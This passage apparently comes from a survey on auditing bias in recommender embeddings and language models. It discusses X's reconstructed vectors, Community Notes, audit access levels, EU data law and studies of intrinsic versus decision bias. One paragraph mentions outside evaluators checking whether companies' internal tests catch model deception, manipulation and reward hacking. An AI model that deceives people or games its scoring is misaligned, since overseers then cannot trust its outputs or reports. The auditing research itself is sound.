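| Use the second objective with a very small λ | 0.33 |
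| Whiten the user vectors | 0.60 |

With the last choice, the cosine measures whether the same people get high scores for both podcasts. The two users' scores are (3, 1) for one podcast and (1, 3) for the other, so the cosine between these lists is 6/10 = 0.60. Steck and colleagues suggest this kind of remedy, comparing predicted scores instead of embeddings. For a softmax model, the auditor should first subtract each user's average score.

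### When the data cannot say who is neutral

In these examples, the arbitrary choice affects only the audit. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, describe a case where it can affect what people see. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, lets volunteers write notes on posts and rate each other's notes. It tries to show notes that are good in themselves, not just popular with one political side. At its core is a latent factor model:

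rating = note's quality + reviewer's ideology × note's leaning

Suppose Note A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left (−1), while Note B has a quality of 0.6 and leans right (+1). Three reviewers have ideologies of −0.5, 0 and 2. If we subtract 1 from every reviewer's ideology and add each note's leaning to its quality, Note A's quality becomes −0.2 and Note B's becomes 1.6.

| Reviewer's ideology, before and after | Rating of Note A | Rating of Note B |
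|---|---|---|
| −0.5, −1.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0, −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2, 1 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

Both versions reproduce all six ratings exactly, but a different note is better in each. For example, the third reviewer's rating of Note A is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 in the first version and −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 in the second. Gamba and colleagues prove that no method can recover the order of quality from ratings alone, because the ratings don't determine which reviewer is neutral.

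The software's penalty on large numbers determines which answer it returns. Under simplifying assumptions, including that quality is unrelated to leaning, this penalty moves the neutral point part of the way towards the average reviewer. If reviewers lean right on average, right-leaning notes get too much credit. In simulations with an average ideology of 2, the theory predicted a neutral point of 0.80, and two ways of estimating it gave 0.72 and 0.78.

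Gamba and colleagues used only synthetic data and did not model the real system's extra filters, so they haven't shown that Community Notes favours one side. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes a variant with extra penalties and sign rules that pick out one solution. These make the answer stable, but checking whether the chosen neutral point is right requires outside information, such as expert grades of notes or whether a note cites its sources.

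An auditor of embeddings can make the same mistake by treating zero on a learned political axis as the political centre. If most users lean one way, zero may instead be the typical user's position.

### Which systems are affected, and what to check

Steck and colleagues, who work at Netflix, don't name any production system that has the problem. Public information rules it out for parts of a few systems. X's networks for representing users and posts both output normalised vectors when the system looks for candidate posts, according to *retrieval model*, a documentation page for code that X has released. The online marketplace Allegro also normalises vectors inside its model for finding similar products, as *Suggest, Complement, Inspire* (2025) reports. But published code may differ from what a company runs. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that X's 2025 code release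 lacked model weights and configuration values that the live system depends on.

Beattie and colleagues don't mention whether Spotify's podcast model normalises its vectors. If it doesn't, the size of its association scores partly reflects an arbitrary scale. The accuracy of a probe trained and tested on the same kind of vector is safer evidence than those scores.

Before trusting a cosine, an auditor should find out whether the model normalised its vectors during training and whether the live system ranks by the same score. If training used plain dot products, the auditor should also find out what the penalty applied to. Retraining with different random seeds and values of λ shows how much the bias score moves, but a stable score could still be arbitrary, because the same software may produce a similar scale every time. Calculating the gap in predicted scores between men and women for the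 same podcasts is more informative. If sports leans male relative to true crime by cosine but not by predicted score, the auditor shouldn't report the cosine result as a bias in what the model recommends.

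## What can outsiders audit when a company holds the model and the data?

Most of these checks require the company's own vectors. Beattie and colleagues had podcast vectors and listeners' genders because they conducted an internal audit at Spotify. Outsiders usually have neither, but they can try to rebuild the vectors from what the system shows people, read any code the company has released, test the outputs, or ask for access.

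### Rebuilding X's vectors from its suggestions

X has a "Who to follow" panel that suggests accounts to each user. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) uses these suggestions to estimate the vectors behind them. The researchers recruited volunteers in France through the news media and advertisements on the platform, and offered them an analysis of their own feeds instead of money. Each volunteer installed a browser plug-in that recorded the suggestions X displayed. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers donated about 2.5 million suggestions. The researchers kept the accounts that X had suggested to at least two volunteers, for a total of 26,509 users including the volunteers.

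X's engineers had already published the form of the calculation. Each user has a vector of 256 numbers, and so does each kind of link, such as "follow" or "Who to follow". The score of a candidate account t for a user s is

score = (s + r) · t

where r is the vector for the kind of link. Suppose s is (1, 0) and r is (0, 1), so their sum is (1, 1). A candidate at (1, 1) scores 2, and one at (1, −2) scores −1. The logistic function σ turns these scores into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27. If X suggested the first account and not the second, training nudges the vectors to raise the first score and lower the second.

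The 110,164 links from suggestions gave a poor fit on their own, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added the 4,441,670 follow links among the same users. For each real link, they generated three false ones, some to friends of friends whom X had not suggested. The fit was best when each suggestion counted 1.67 times as much as each follow link.

They tested the result on suggestions they had held back. The AUC was 0.700, so an account that X had suggested outscored a friend of a friend that it had not suggested 70% of the time. Simple rules, such as suggesting the friends of friends with the most followers, did worse than guessing (0.423 to 0.467). In another test, the model ranked held-out suggestions alongside 100 friends of friends that X had not suggested, and its top choice was a real suggestion 72.5% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random guess would have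 been right more often than once in 101 tries. On average, 6.4 of the top ten were real, so the lists must have contained several real suggestions.

The reconstruction is a rough approximation. It leaves out signals that X uses, such as likes and reposts, and the rules X applies after ranking. It also depends on who volunteered, and the volunteers who described themselves were mostly left-leaning men over 35. When the researchers repeated the fit on the full data, the new vectors accounted for about 85% of the variance in the old ones after the best linear alignment. When they used suggestions from only the 186 volunteers known to be over 35, this share fell to 55%.

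### Searching for a political direction

The political labels came from an existing dataset that places French users on a scale where 0 is the position of the most left-wing party and 10 is that of the most right-wing. Its creators inferred each user's position from the members of parliament the user followed, and calibrated the scale with a survey of political scientists. Only 8,249 of the 26,509 users had a political label. For age and gender, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a model that predicts both from a user's photo, name and biography.

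For each attribute, they searched for the direction w along which users' positions, u · w, correlated most strongly with that attribute. For a single attribute, this amounts to a linear regression with 256 weights.

| Attribute | Correlation along the best direction |
|---|---|
| Left–right position | 0.887 |
| Hostility to elites | 0.863 |
| Interest in news | 0.848 |
| Popularity | 0.730 |
| Age | 0.562 |
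| Gender | 0.384 |

Like the accuracy of an unregularised probe, these correlations don't depend on the arbitrary scale of the vectors.

A search with 256 free weights will always find some correlation, even when the labels are meaningless. For n users, this chance correlation is typically about √(256/n), or 0.18 for 8,249 users. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti shuffled the labels and repeated the search, only 1% of the correlations exceeded 0.194. Chance therefore explains very little of the 0.887 correlation, and the standard correction for the number of weights lowers it only to about 0.88.

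A bigger problem is that the political labels and most of the reconstruction both come from whom people follow. Follow links outnumbered suggestions 40 to 1, so they made up about 96% of the total weight in the fit, even with the extra weight on suggestions. Someone who follows left-wing politicians probably also follows other left-wing accounts, so the same behaviour shapes both the label and the vector.

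Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that the follow network largely determines their vectors, but argue that if part of X's data is enough to learn users' politics, the full system can learn them too. This is a reasonable argument that X's system can represent politics, but it doesn't show that X's own vectors would give a correlation near 0.887. A cleaner test would fit the vectors to suggestions alone and compare them with volunteers' self-reported political positions. These vectors would be noisier, since the AUC without follow links was below 0.65.

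The table also doesn't show that X encodes politics more strongly than gender. The gender labels contain errors, which lower any correlation with them. The users with political labels all followed at least three members of parliament, so their politics may be unusually easy to infer. The method might find a much weaker political signal in users who don't follow politicians.

The political direction is also not entirely separate from the others. Users' left–right positions had a correlation of 0.172 with their positions along the age direction, −0.275 with gender and 0.404 with popularity. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the political direction was nearly at right angles to the directions for age and gender, but this is less informative because two random directions in a space of 256 dimensions usually are too.

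### Taking the politics out

To test whether political information affected suggestions, the researchers removed it from every vector, one direction at a time, as in iterative nullspace projection. They stopped when the strongest remaining correlation was no longer distinguishable from chance. Unlike adversarial training, this method doesn't require retraining the recommender. They then generated 50 suggestions for each user with the original vectors and 50 with the edited ones.

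The new suggestions were more politically mixed, with diversity rising by about half a standard deviation (0.477). The topics hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.948 between what the old and new suggested accounts posted about. Removing other attributes changed the suggestions less. So the political direction affects suggestions in the reconstructed model, though nobody outside X can test this in the live one.

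Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the edit barely affects relevance, but they measured relevance by topic, and two accounts can post about the same news from opposite sides. No user saw the new suggestions. The edited vectors contained 20.6% less information about which suggestions X had made, so the edit removed information that X's system was using.

Removing linear information isn't always enough, though the researchers also argue that it is, because X ranks accounts by dot products. Suppose half of left-wing users are at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), while half of right-wing users are at (0, 1) and half at (0, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so no direction correlates with politics. But if we ignore r, a left-wing user at (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with others at the same point and 0 with every right-wing user, so her top suggestions would all be left-wing.

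### A recommender with nothing hidden

In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) avoided the need for reconstruction by training their own recommender on real behaviour. They counted how often each of about 40,000 French Twitter users had shared links to each of 426,014 web domains, including news sites. Their latent factor model learned 12 numbers for each user and each domain from these counts alone. Its top ten suggestions contained 35% of the domains it was supposed to predict, compared with about 0.01% for random guessing.

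To find out what each of the 12 dimensions represented, they calculated how far users with a given political position were from the average:

shift = (average for users at that position − average for all users) / standard deviation

A group's shift on a dimension is its average minus the average for all users, divided by the standard deviation. If far-right users average 0.05, all users average 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the shift is 1.5. The average size of these shifts across the political scale was 0.94 for one dimension and 0.59 for another. No dimension scored above 0.16 for age or 0.14 for gender. Left-wing news sites had high values on the first of the two political dimensions, and right-wing and nationalist sites had high values on the second.

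The model probably used two dimensions instead of one because this type of model doesn't allow negative numbers, so it needs a separate dimension for each side. If negative numbers were allowed, a single dimension could use −1 for the left and 1 for the right. Both sides would then match their own news sites, since (−1) × (−1) and 1 × 1 both equal 1.

This experiment partly addresses the objection about follow links. The political labels again came from whom people followed, but the recommender learned only from the links they shared. The categories of news sites came from a third source, the hyperlinks between the sites. The recommender is still much simpler than X's, and its users were again people who followed politicians.

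Faverjon and colleagues then weakened the two political dimensions by multiplying users' and domains' values by 1 − α. At α = 0.5, each dimension contributes a quarter as much to the score, because both factors in the product are halved. At α = 1, it contributes nothing. Accuracy fell by 0.02 for right-leaning users and 0.11 for far-left users. The 0.11 loss is large compared with an overall accuracy of 0.35, although the researchers call both losses marginal.

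The recommendations became more centrist but less diverse, whereas diversity rose in the X reconstruction. Suppose a left-wing user gets five left-wing sites at position 2 and five mainstream sites at position 5, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5. If mainstream sites replace the left-wing ones, all ten are at 5 and the standard deviation is 0. The effect of removing political information therefore depends on what the recommender suggests instead, which here was the large mainstream outlets that almost everyone shares.

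### What X's published code reveals

X has also published some of its code. Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 version of the code for the "For You" timeline, about 615,000 lines in all. They started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the components and data that produced it. They also checked that the live product could reach each piece of code, and sorted the components into four levels.

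| Level | What the auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are out |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values in use | A factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | That the code calls a service, and what comes back | The main ranking model |
| IV. Opaque | A name | The table of "evergreen" posts |

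One reply can pass through all these kinds of component. If the viewer doesn't follow the author, the code multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 for that reason and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, leaving 56% of the original score. But X can override both multipliers in the live system. The original score comes from a model that isn't in the release, and the 30 weights that combine the model's predictions are all 0 in the published code.

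Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the released code depends on something outside it, several of which matter for auditing representations. For example, the code refers to a system that groups about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, but doesn't show what any community represents. The similarity scores come from an outside service, so an auditor can learn that similarity between users and posts affects the timeline, but can't measure whether the scores separate users and posts by politics.

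In the released code, X's language model, Grok, can label posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics, and the researchers found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. But if X turns on a logging option, the system records how many left, right and neutral posts it showed each viewer, along with the viewer's ID. The option is off by default, and the code doesn't show whether X has turned it on or who uses the logs.

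Abandoned parts of the release refer to 36 parameters that no longer exist. Checking which code was reachable kept Bekavac and Mayer from counting these as more missing pieces. They didn't analyse the rewritten recommender that X published in a separate repository in January 2026.

Outsiders can run experiments to measure how a feed affects people, without access to its code or vectors. In one study of X in 2023, described by Bocconi University, seven weeks of exposure to the algorithm shifted people's attitudes by roughly 0.1 standard deviations on several political measures. Such an experiment can show that the system has an effect, but not whether the cause is a political direction in the vectors, a ranking weight or something else.

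### Levels of access to a language model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities or embeddings. White-box access covers the weights and all internal states, and also lets the auditor fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access gives the auditor information about how the company built and uses the model, including its training data.

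For a bias audit, the differences are roughly these:

| What the auditor has | What she can do |
|---|---|
| Text replies only | Compare replies to counterfactual pairs |
| Token probabilities | Measure how much more likely "she" is than "he" after "The nurse said that" |
| An embedding service | Run association tests and probes on the vectors it returns |
| Open weights | Probe every layer, train sparse autoencoders, patch or erase internal states |
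| Training data and documentation | Look for the source of an association |

A company that sells both a chatbot and an embedding service may use different models for them, so a biased embedding may reveal nothing about the chatbot. Bai and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-4. Open weights solve it only for the released model, and they usually come without the training data.

Casper and colleagues make several arguments against relying on black-box access. An auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones she thinks of. A developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it and leave the underlying problem in place. The auditor also can't study parts of the system separately. If a chatbot refuses to say which of two candidates is lazier, she can't tell whether the model has no preference or a filter blocked its answer.

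*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs and has some advantages over deeper access: it works the same way for every kind of model, carries fewer risks, and produces evidence of how the system behaves. A probe of the model's hidden states doesn't provide that evidence. If a hiring model rejects an application from Lakisha and accepts the same one from Emily, the auditor has found unequal treatment without needing to examine the hidden states.

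The two positions are compatible, since Casper and colleagues don't propose giving up output tests. Karvonen and Marks used output tests and internal analysis in their hiring study. They found racial gaps in the decisions of both closed and open models, but could trace and reduce those gaps internally only in the open ones.

Companies may refuse white-box access because they fear someone will copy the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. An auditor could send a probe to the company's servers and get back its accuracy on each layer. They also suggest secure rooms and legal agreements, which have precedents in audits of other industries.

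### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced deeper access for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

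These programmes focus on risks other than bias. OpenAI's assessors will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. A team with this kind of access could probably also test whether a model's hidden states affect how it treats job applicants, but that is not a stated aim of any of these projects.

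Safety assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI show what an embedded bias auditor could expect. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted material. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

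A bias auditor might accept a delay in publishing findings so that a company can fix a discriminatory hiring model, but redactions would be harder to accept because rejected applicants and regulators may need the redacted evidence.

### A legal right to data

European law gives some outsiders a right to data, whether or not the company wants to share it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks they create for fundamental rights, elections and public debate, including risks from their recommenders. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can get the non-public data they need to study these risks. Regulators can also require a platform to explain how its recommender works.

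The law doesn't mention source code or embeddings, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that nothing in Article 40(4) excludes code. Researchers could use their 13 gaps as a list of requests, starting with the live ranking weights and the definitions of Grok's political labels. A researcher studying representations could ask for a sample of user vectors. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, so researchers have a better chance if they ask for a specific measurement instead of the whole model.

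Regulators have begun to enforce researchers' right to access data under the EU's Digital Services Act. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, one of which concerned this access. But the right covers only very large platforms and search engines, so it doesn't help someone who wants to examine the language model an employer uses to screen job applications.

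### The sensitive data that an audit needs

An auditor with a full set of user vectors can't find a direction for gender, ethnicity or politics unless she also has labels for that attribute. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data that reveal political opinions, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research. Article 9 doesn't list gender or age, so repeating the podcast audit is legally easier than running a similar one for ethnicity.

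The same article may apply to the recommender itself. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that X's system processes political opinions as the GDPR defines them, even though nobody designed it to. If regulators count such unintended profiles as political data, they warn, many ordinary recommenders may be illegal. If regulators don't, a company could find the political direction, use it to target people and claim that it never processed anyone's political opinions.

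In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR's protection of sensitive data extends to data that reveal a sensitive characteristic only indirectly. But a user's vector reveals their politics only to someone who has found the right direction in the vector space, and finding it requires users whose politics are already labelled. A regulator could therefore treat a company that has searched for this direction more strictly than one that has not, which would discourage companies from checking their systems for political bias.

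Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, which could include recommenders. Both the current rule and the proposal cover companies that build or use AI, so an outside researcher has to rely on the GDPR's exceptions.

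The argument for letting auditors use sensitive data is that discrimination can continue even when nobody records the characteristic. Spotify's podcast model still encoded gender after gender was removed from its inputs, and detecting this required gender labels for users. If auditors can't collect labels, they have to guess them from names or photos, and those guesses may be least accurate for the groups that most need protection.

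The argument against such an audit is that it creates a new risk for the people it is meant to protect. A file that lists thousands of people by political position could leak, or a government could demand it. Advertisers and political parties could also use a published method for finding a political direction. The 682 volunteers in the X study gave informed consent, but most of the users with political labels had never joined the study.

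As safeguards, Faverjon and colleagues entered their processing of political data in their university's GDPR register and got approval from its ethics committee. Using only people who consent would protect users better, but it would limit the analysis. A direction fitted to 682 people with 256 free weights would typically correlate at about 0.61 with the labels used to find it, even if it had no real link to politics, so the auditor would have to test it on other people. With 300 volunteers held out for this test, half left-wing and half right-wing, she could reliably detect an AUC of about 0.58 or higher.

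An outside auditor might not need to see the company's vectors. Volunteers could give her their political positions and account names, and the company could run her probe on its own servers and return only the AUC. She would hold sensitive data only about people who had agreed to it, and the company would keep its model secret. To prevent the company from learning the volunteers' politics, the two sides would need a secure environment that neither could read in full. The auditor would also need proof that the company had used the vectors from its live system.

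## Do biased representations predict biased decisions?

An auditor can get a probe's AUC from a company's servers without learning whether the system treats anyone unfairly. If intrinsic bias reliably predicted extrinsic bias, she could use the AUC as an early warning and run slower tests of decisions only on the systems it flagged. Researchers have looked for this link mostly in language models, and their results seem to contradict one another.

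### Hundreds of models and no reliable correlation

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained word embeddings with two algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and measured the embeddings' bias with WEAT. They then built systems on top of the embeddings and measured the bias of those systems.

One system did coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. It was tested on WinoBias, a benchmark of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The system was biased if it linked "he" to the physician more reliably than "she". The other system detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and was biased if it worked better for tweets aimed at one group than at another. The researchers compared precision (the share of the system's positive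 answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds).

The researchers needed many data points to measure a correlation, so they raised and lowered the bias of each embedding. They either removed sentences from the training text that fitted or contradicted a stereotype, or pushed word vectors together or apart after training. They avoided subtracting a gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that this leaves the clusters of gendered words in place.

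For English coreference, there was a moderate positive correlation in word2vec embeddings and none in fastText. For English hate speech, there was no overall correlation. Recall had a moderate positive correlation with WEAT when the vectors were moved and a moderate negative one when the training text was changed. In Spanish, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants showed an overall positive correlation.

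The results for the unmodified embeddings were just as hard to interpret. Hate speech detectors built on fastText were 10 points more precise for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, while those built on word2vec were 4 points less precise for tweets aimed at men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

### Did both measures ask about the same bias?

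The WEAT lists in that study linked gender with careers, maths and science, while WinoBias is about particular jobs. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings for each setting and took the WEAT words from the test data. For WinoBias, these were its stereotyped jobs and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". The table gives the range of correlations across both embedding algorithms.

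| System and type of bias | Standard WEAT lists | Matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The coreference result is striking, but the experiment's design favoured a strong correlation. Katô and Miyao created the different levels of bias by altering the embeddings of the jobs and pronouns that WEAT then measured, along with those of their close neighbours. The correlation shows that moving "secretary" towards "she" changes how the system resolves pronouns. It is weaker evidence about embeddings that differ for ordinary reasons, such as training on different text. Even when WEAT was 0, the coreference system had a performance gap of about 0.1.

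Hate speech may be harder to predict because it depends on the whole tweet. A coreference system compares two jobs with a pronoun, much as WEAT does, but a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

The choice of performance measure also matters. Suppose 20 of 100 tweets in African American English are hateful, and a detector flags 20 tweets, 15 of them correctly. Its precision and recall are both 75%. If it becomes more likely to flag tweets in the dialect, it might flag 30, 18 of them correctly. Precision falls to 60%, but recall rises to 90%. The F1 score, which combines the two, only falls from 0.75 to 0.72, although the detector now flags 12 harmless tweets instead of 5.

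### The same question for language models

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared intrinsic and extrinsic bias measures across 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The intrinsic measures included CEAT, the version of WEAT that samples many contexts, and a measure based on the probabilities of words in template sentences. The extrinsic measures covered toxicity detection and the tone of generated text. The 24 correlations between these measures ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive.

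Matching the measures helped in some cases. When the researchers replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender but stayed at 0.41 for race.

They also found noise in the test data. Some prompts about religion already contained toxic or stereotyped content, so the tone of the output partly reflected the prompt. After they filtered these prompts, the correlation between CEAT and the sentiment of the generated text rose from −0.42 to 0.11. Noise weakens correlations in a predictable way, much as unmarked texts lower a probe's AUC:

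observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If half the variation in each measure is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 will look like 0.4.

The study had two other weaknesses. Only 12 of the models were suitable for generating text, and with 12 data points a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant. Cao and colleagues also summarised each model by how much its scores varied between groups, which doesn't show which group fares worse, since scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three groups have the same variance as scores of 3, 2 and 1.

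*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) also found mixed results when it compared intrinsic measures with bias in occupation classification. Some measures, including a variant of WEAT, correlated strongly with that bias, while others correlated more weakly. The comparison used only five models, so even a correlation of 0.85 would not have been statistically significant.

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) used compression, a different kind of intrinsic measure that looked more promising. It comes from the minimum description length probes in Section 4. Sending 1,000 evenly split gender labels takes 1,000 bits. If a probe on the model's representations reduces this to 250 bits, the compression is 4. A higher value means gender is easier to extract. According to Katô and Miyao, compression correlated fairly well with extrinsic bias,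 though the study covered only gender. Unlike WEAT, compression needs no stereotype word lists, but it can't show which stereotype a model has learned.

### When fine-tuning overwrites the bias

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether changing a model's bias before fine-tuning changes its decisions afterwards. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from online biographies with pronouns removed, and to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. For occupations, the intrinsic measure was the model's preference for "she" or "he" in sentences about each job.

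Three changes made before fine-tuning had little effect on the occupation classifier's bias: adding random noise to the embeddings, removing bias directions, and replacing the pre-trained weights with random ones. Across occupations, the biases of the versions with and without pre-training correlated at 0.93. At every strength of debiasing, the model was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon's biography as a female surgeon's. In toxicity classification, some changes modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay".

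Intrinsic and extrinsic bias correlated across occupations in the ordinary model (0.43). Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to the fact that the pre-training text and the biographies reflect the same society. In a regression, a 10% increase in women's share of an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's accuracy on women relative to men. A cut in intrinsic bias as large as the one debiasing achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

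But balancing the number of men and women in each occupation hardly changed the classifier's bias either. Equal numbers don't change what the biographies say about male and female nurses, so the classifier can still learn from the differences.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reported more encouraging results. It fine-tuned a model on one task with an added goal of reducing bias, then replaced the final layer and fine-tuned the model on another task without that goal. Some of the reduction in bias carried over to the second task. Steed and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with their own results, because both studies suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite biases from pre-training.

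### Bias that survives prompting

Most people now adapt a language model by writing a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's bias carries over when it is adapted this way, using the same measure before and after adaptation. For each occupation in WinoBias, the score is the percentage of sentences with a male pronoun in which the model chose that occupation, minus the percentage for sentences with a female pronoun. If a model picks "nurse" in 20% of sentences with "he" and 70% with "she", the score is −50 points.

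They calculated this score once from each model's ordinary next-word predictions and again after asking it a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in each of four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. On a question-answering benchmark, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

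These correlations show that the pattern of bias survived, but they don't measure its size. If a prompt cut every occupation's score to a tenth, the correlation would still be 1. In Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced the average bias from 22.0 to 9.9 points, while the correlation was 0.94. Most of the remaining bias was in ambiguous sentences, where either person could be the right answer (17.1 points, compared with 2.7 in unambiguous ones).

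A low correlation doesn't guarantee fairness either. Sivakumar and colleagues added a counter-stereotype to each prompt for Llama 3 8B, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The correlation reversed to −0.62, but the average bias was still 18.1 points, down from 27.8.

### Removing a stereotype before the decision

Correlations can't show whether reducing intrinsic bias would make decisions fairer. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They asked three small models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities the models gave to "women" and "men". On average, Llama 3.1 split the probability 78% to 22% in favor of the stereotyped answer.

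They then retrained each model to minimise

loss = −λ₁U + λ₂L + λ₃(p₁ − p₂)² + λ₄K

U is the error in predicting the stereotyped answer, and it has a minus sign so that training makes the model avoid that answer. L is the error in predicting the other answer. The third term penalises any gap between the probabilities of the two answers, p₁ and p₂, which prevents overcorrection. With an older method that lacked this term, Gemma 2 gave the non-stereotyped answer 100% of the probability. K penalises changes in the model's replies to neutral prompts.

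The retrained models then made predictions about people from three datasets on employment, income and credit. In the income task, each model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table shows the gaps between men and women before and after the stereotype training, for models that the researchers also fine-tuned for the task.

| Model | Gap in answer probabilities | Gap in "high earner" predictions | Gap in error rates |
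|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.399 → 0.362 |

The intrinsic gap fell by 85% to 93%, but the gap in high-earner predictions fell by only 2% to 3%. A logistic regression that used no language model had a gap of 0.326, so most of the disparity came from the income data.

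The gap in positive predictions shrank in eight of nine comparisons across three datasets. If each result were a coin toss, the probability of the gap shrinking in eight or more would be (9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 0.02. But the nine comparisons reuse three models and three datasets, so they aren't independent. Without a control model given the same amount of training on unrelated questions, it's also unclear whether the improvement came from unlearning the stereotypes.

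Arzaghi and colleagues also used the models as frozen feature extractors, passing their embeddings to a logistic regression. Fairness improved in 24 of 27 comparisons, again mostly by small amounts. This test is more relevant to auditing embeddings, because no later fine-tuning could overwrite the change.

### Elite surnames and fair scores

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on Chilean surnames. Each model divided 100 points between possible universities and schools for a person with a given surname. It also scored invented candidates, identical except for their surnames, for academic places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid.

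Gemini gave surnames linked to the Chilean elite 62 more high-status points than common surnames, but its average scores for candidates with the two kinds of surname differed by 0.01 points. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than the study's preset threshold of a tenth of a standard deviation. Across the models, the correlation between the effect on associations and the effect on decisions was 0.20, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.63).

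That correlation estimate is very imprecise. With eight models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which does not rule out a strong correlation. The individual models are better evidence, since some had strong associations but almost no effect on decisions.

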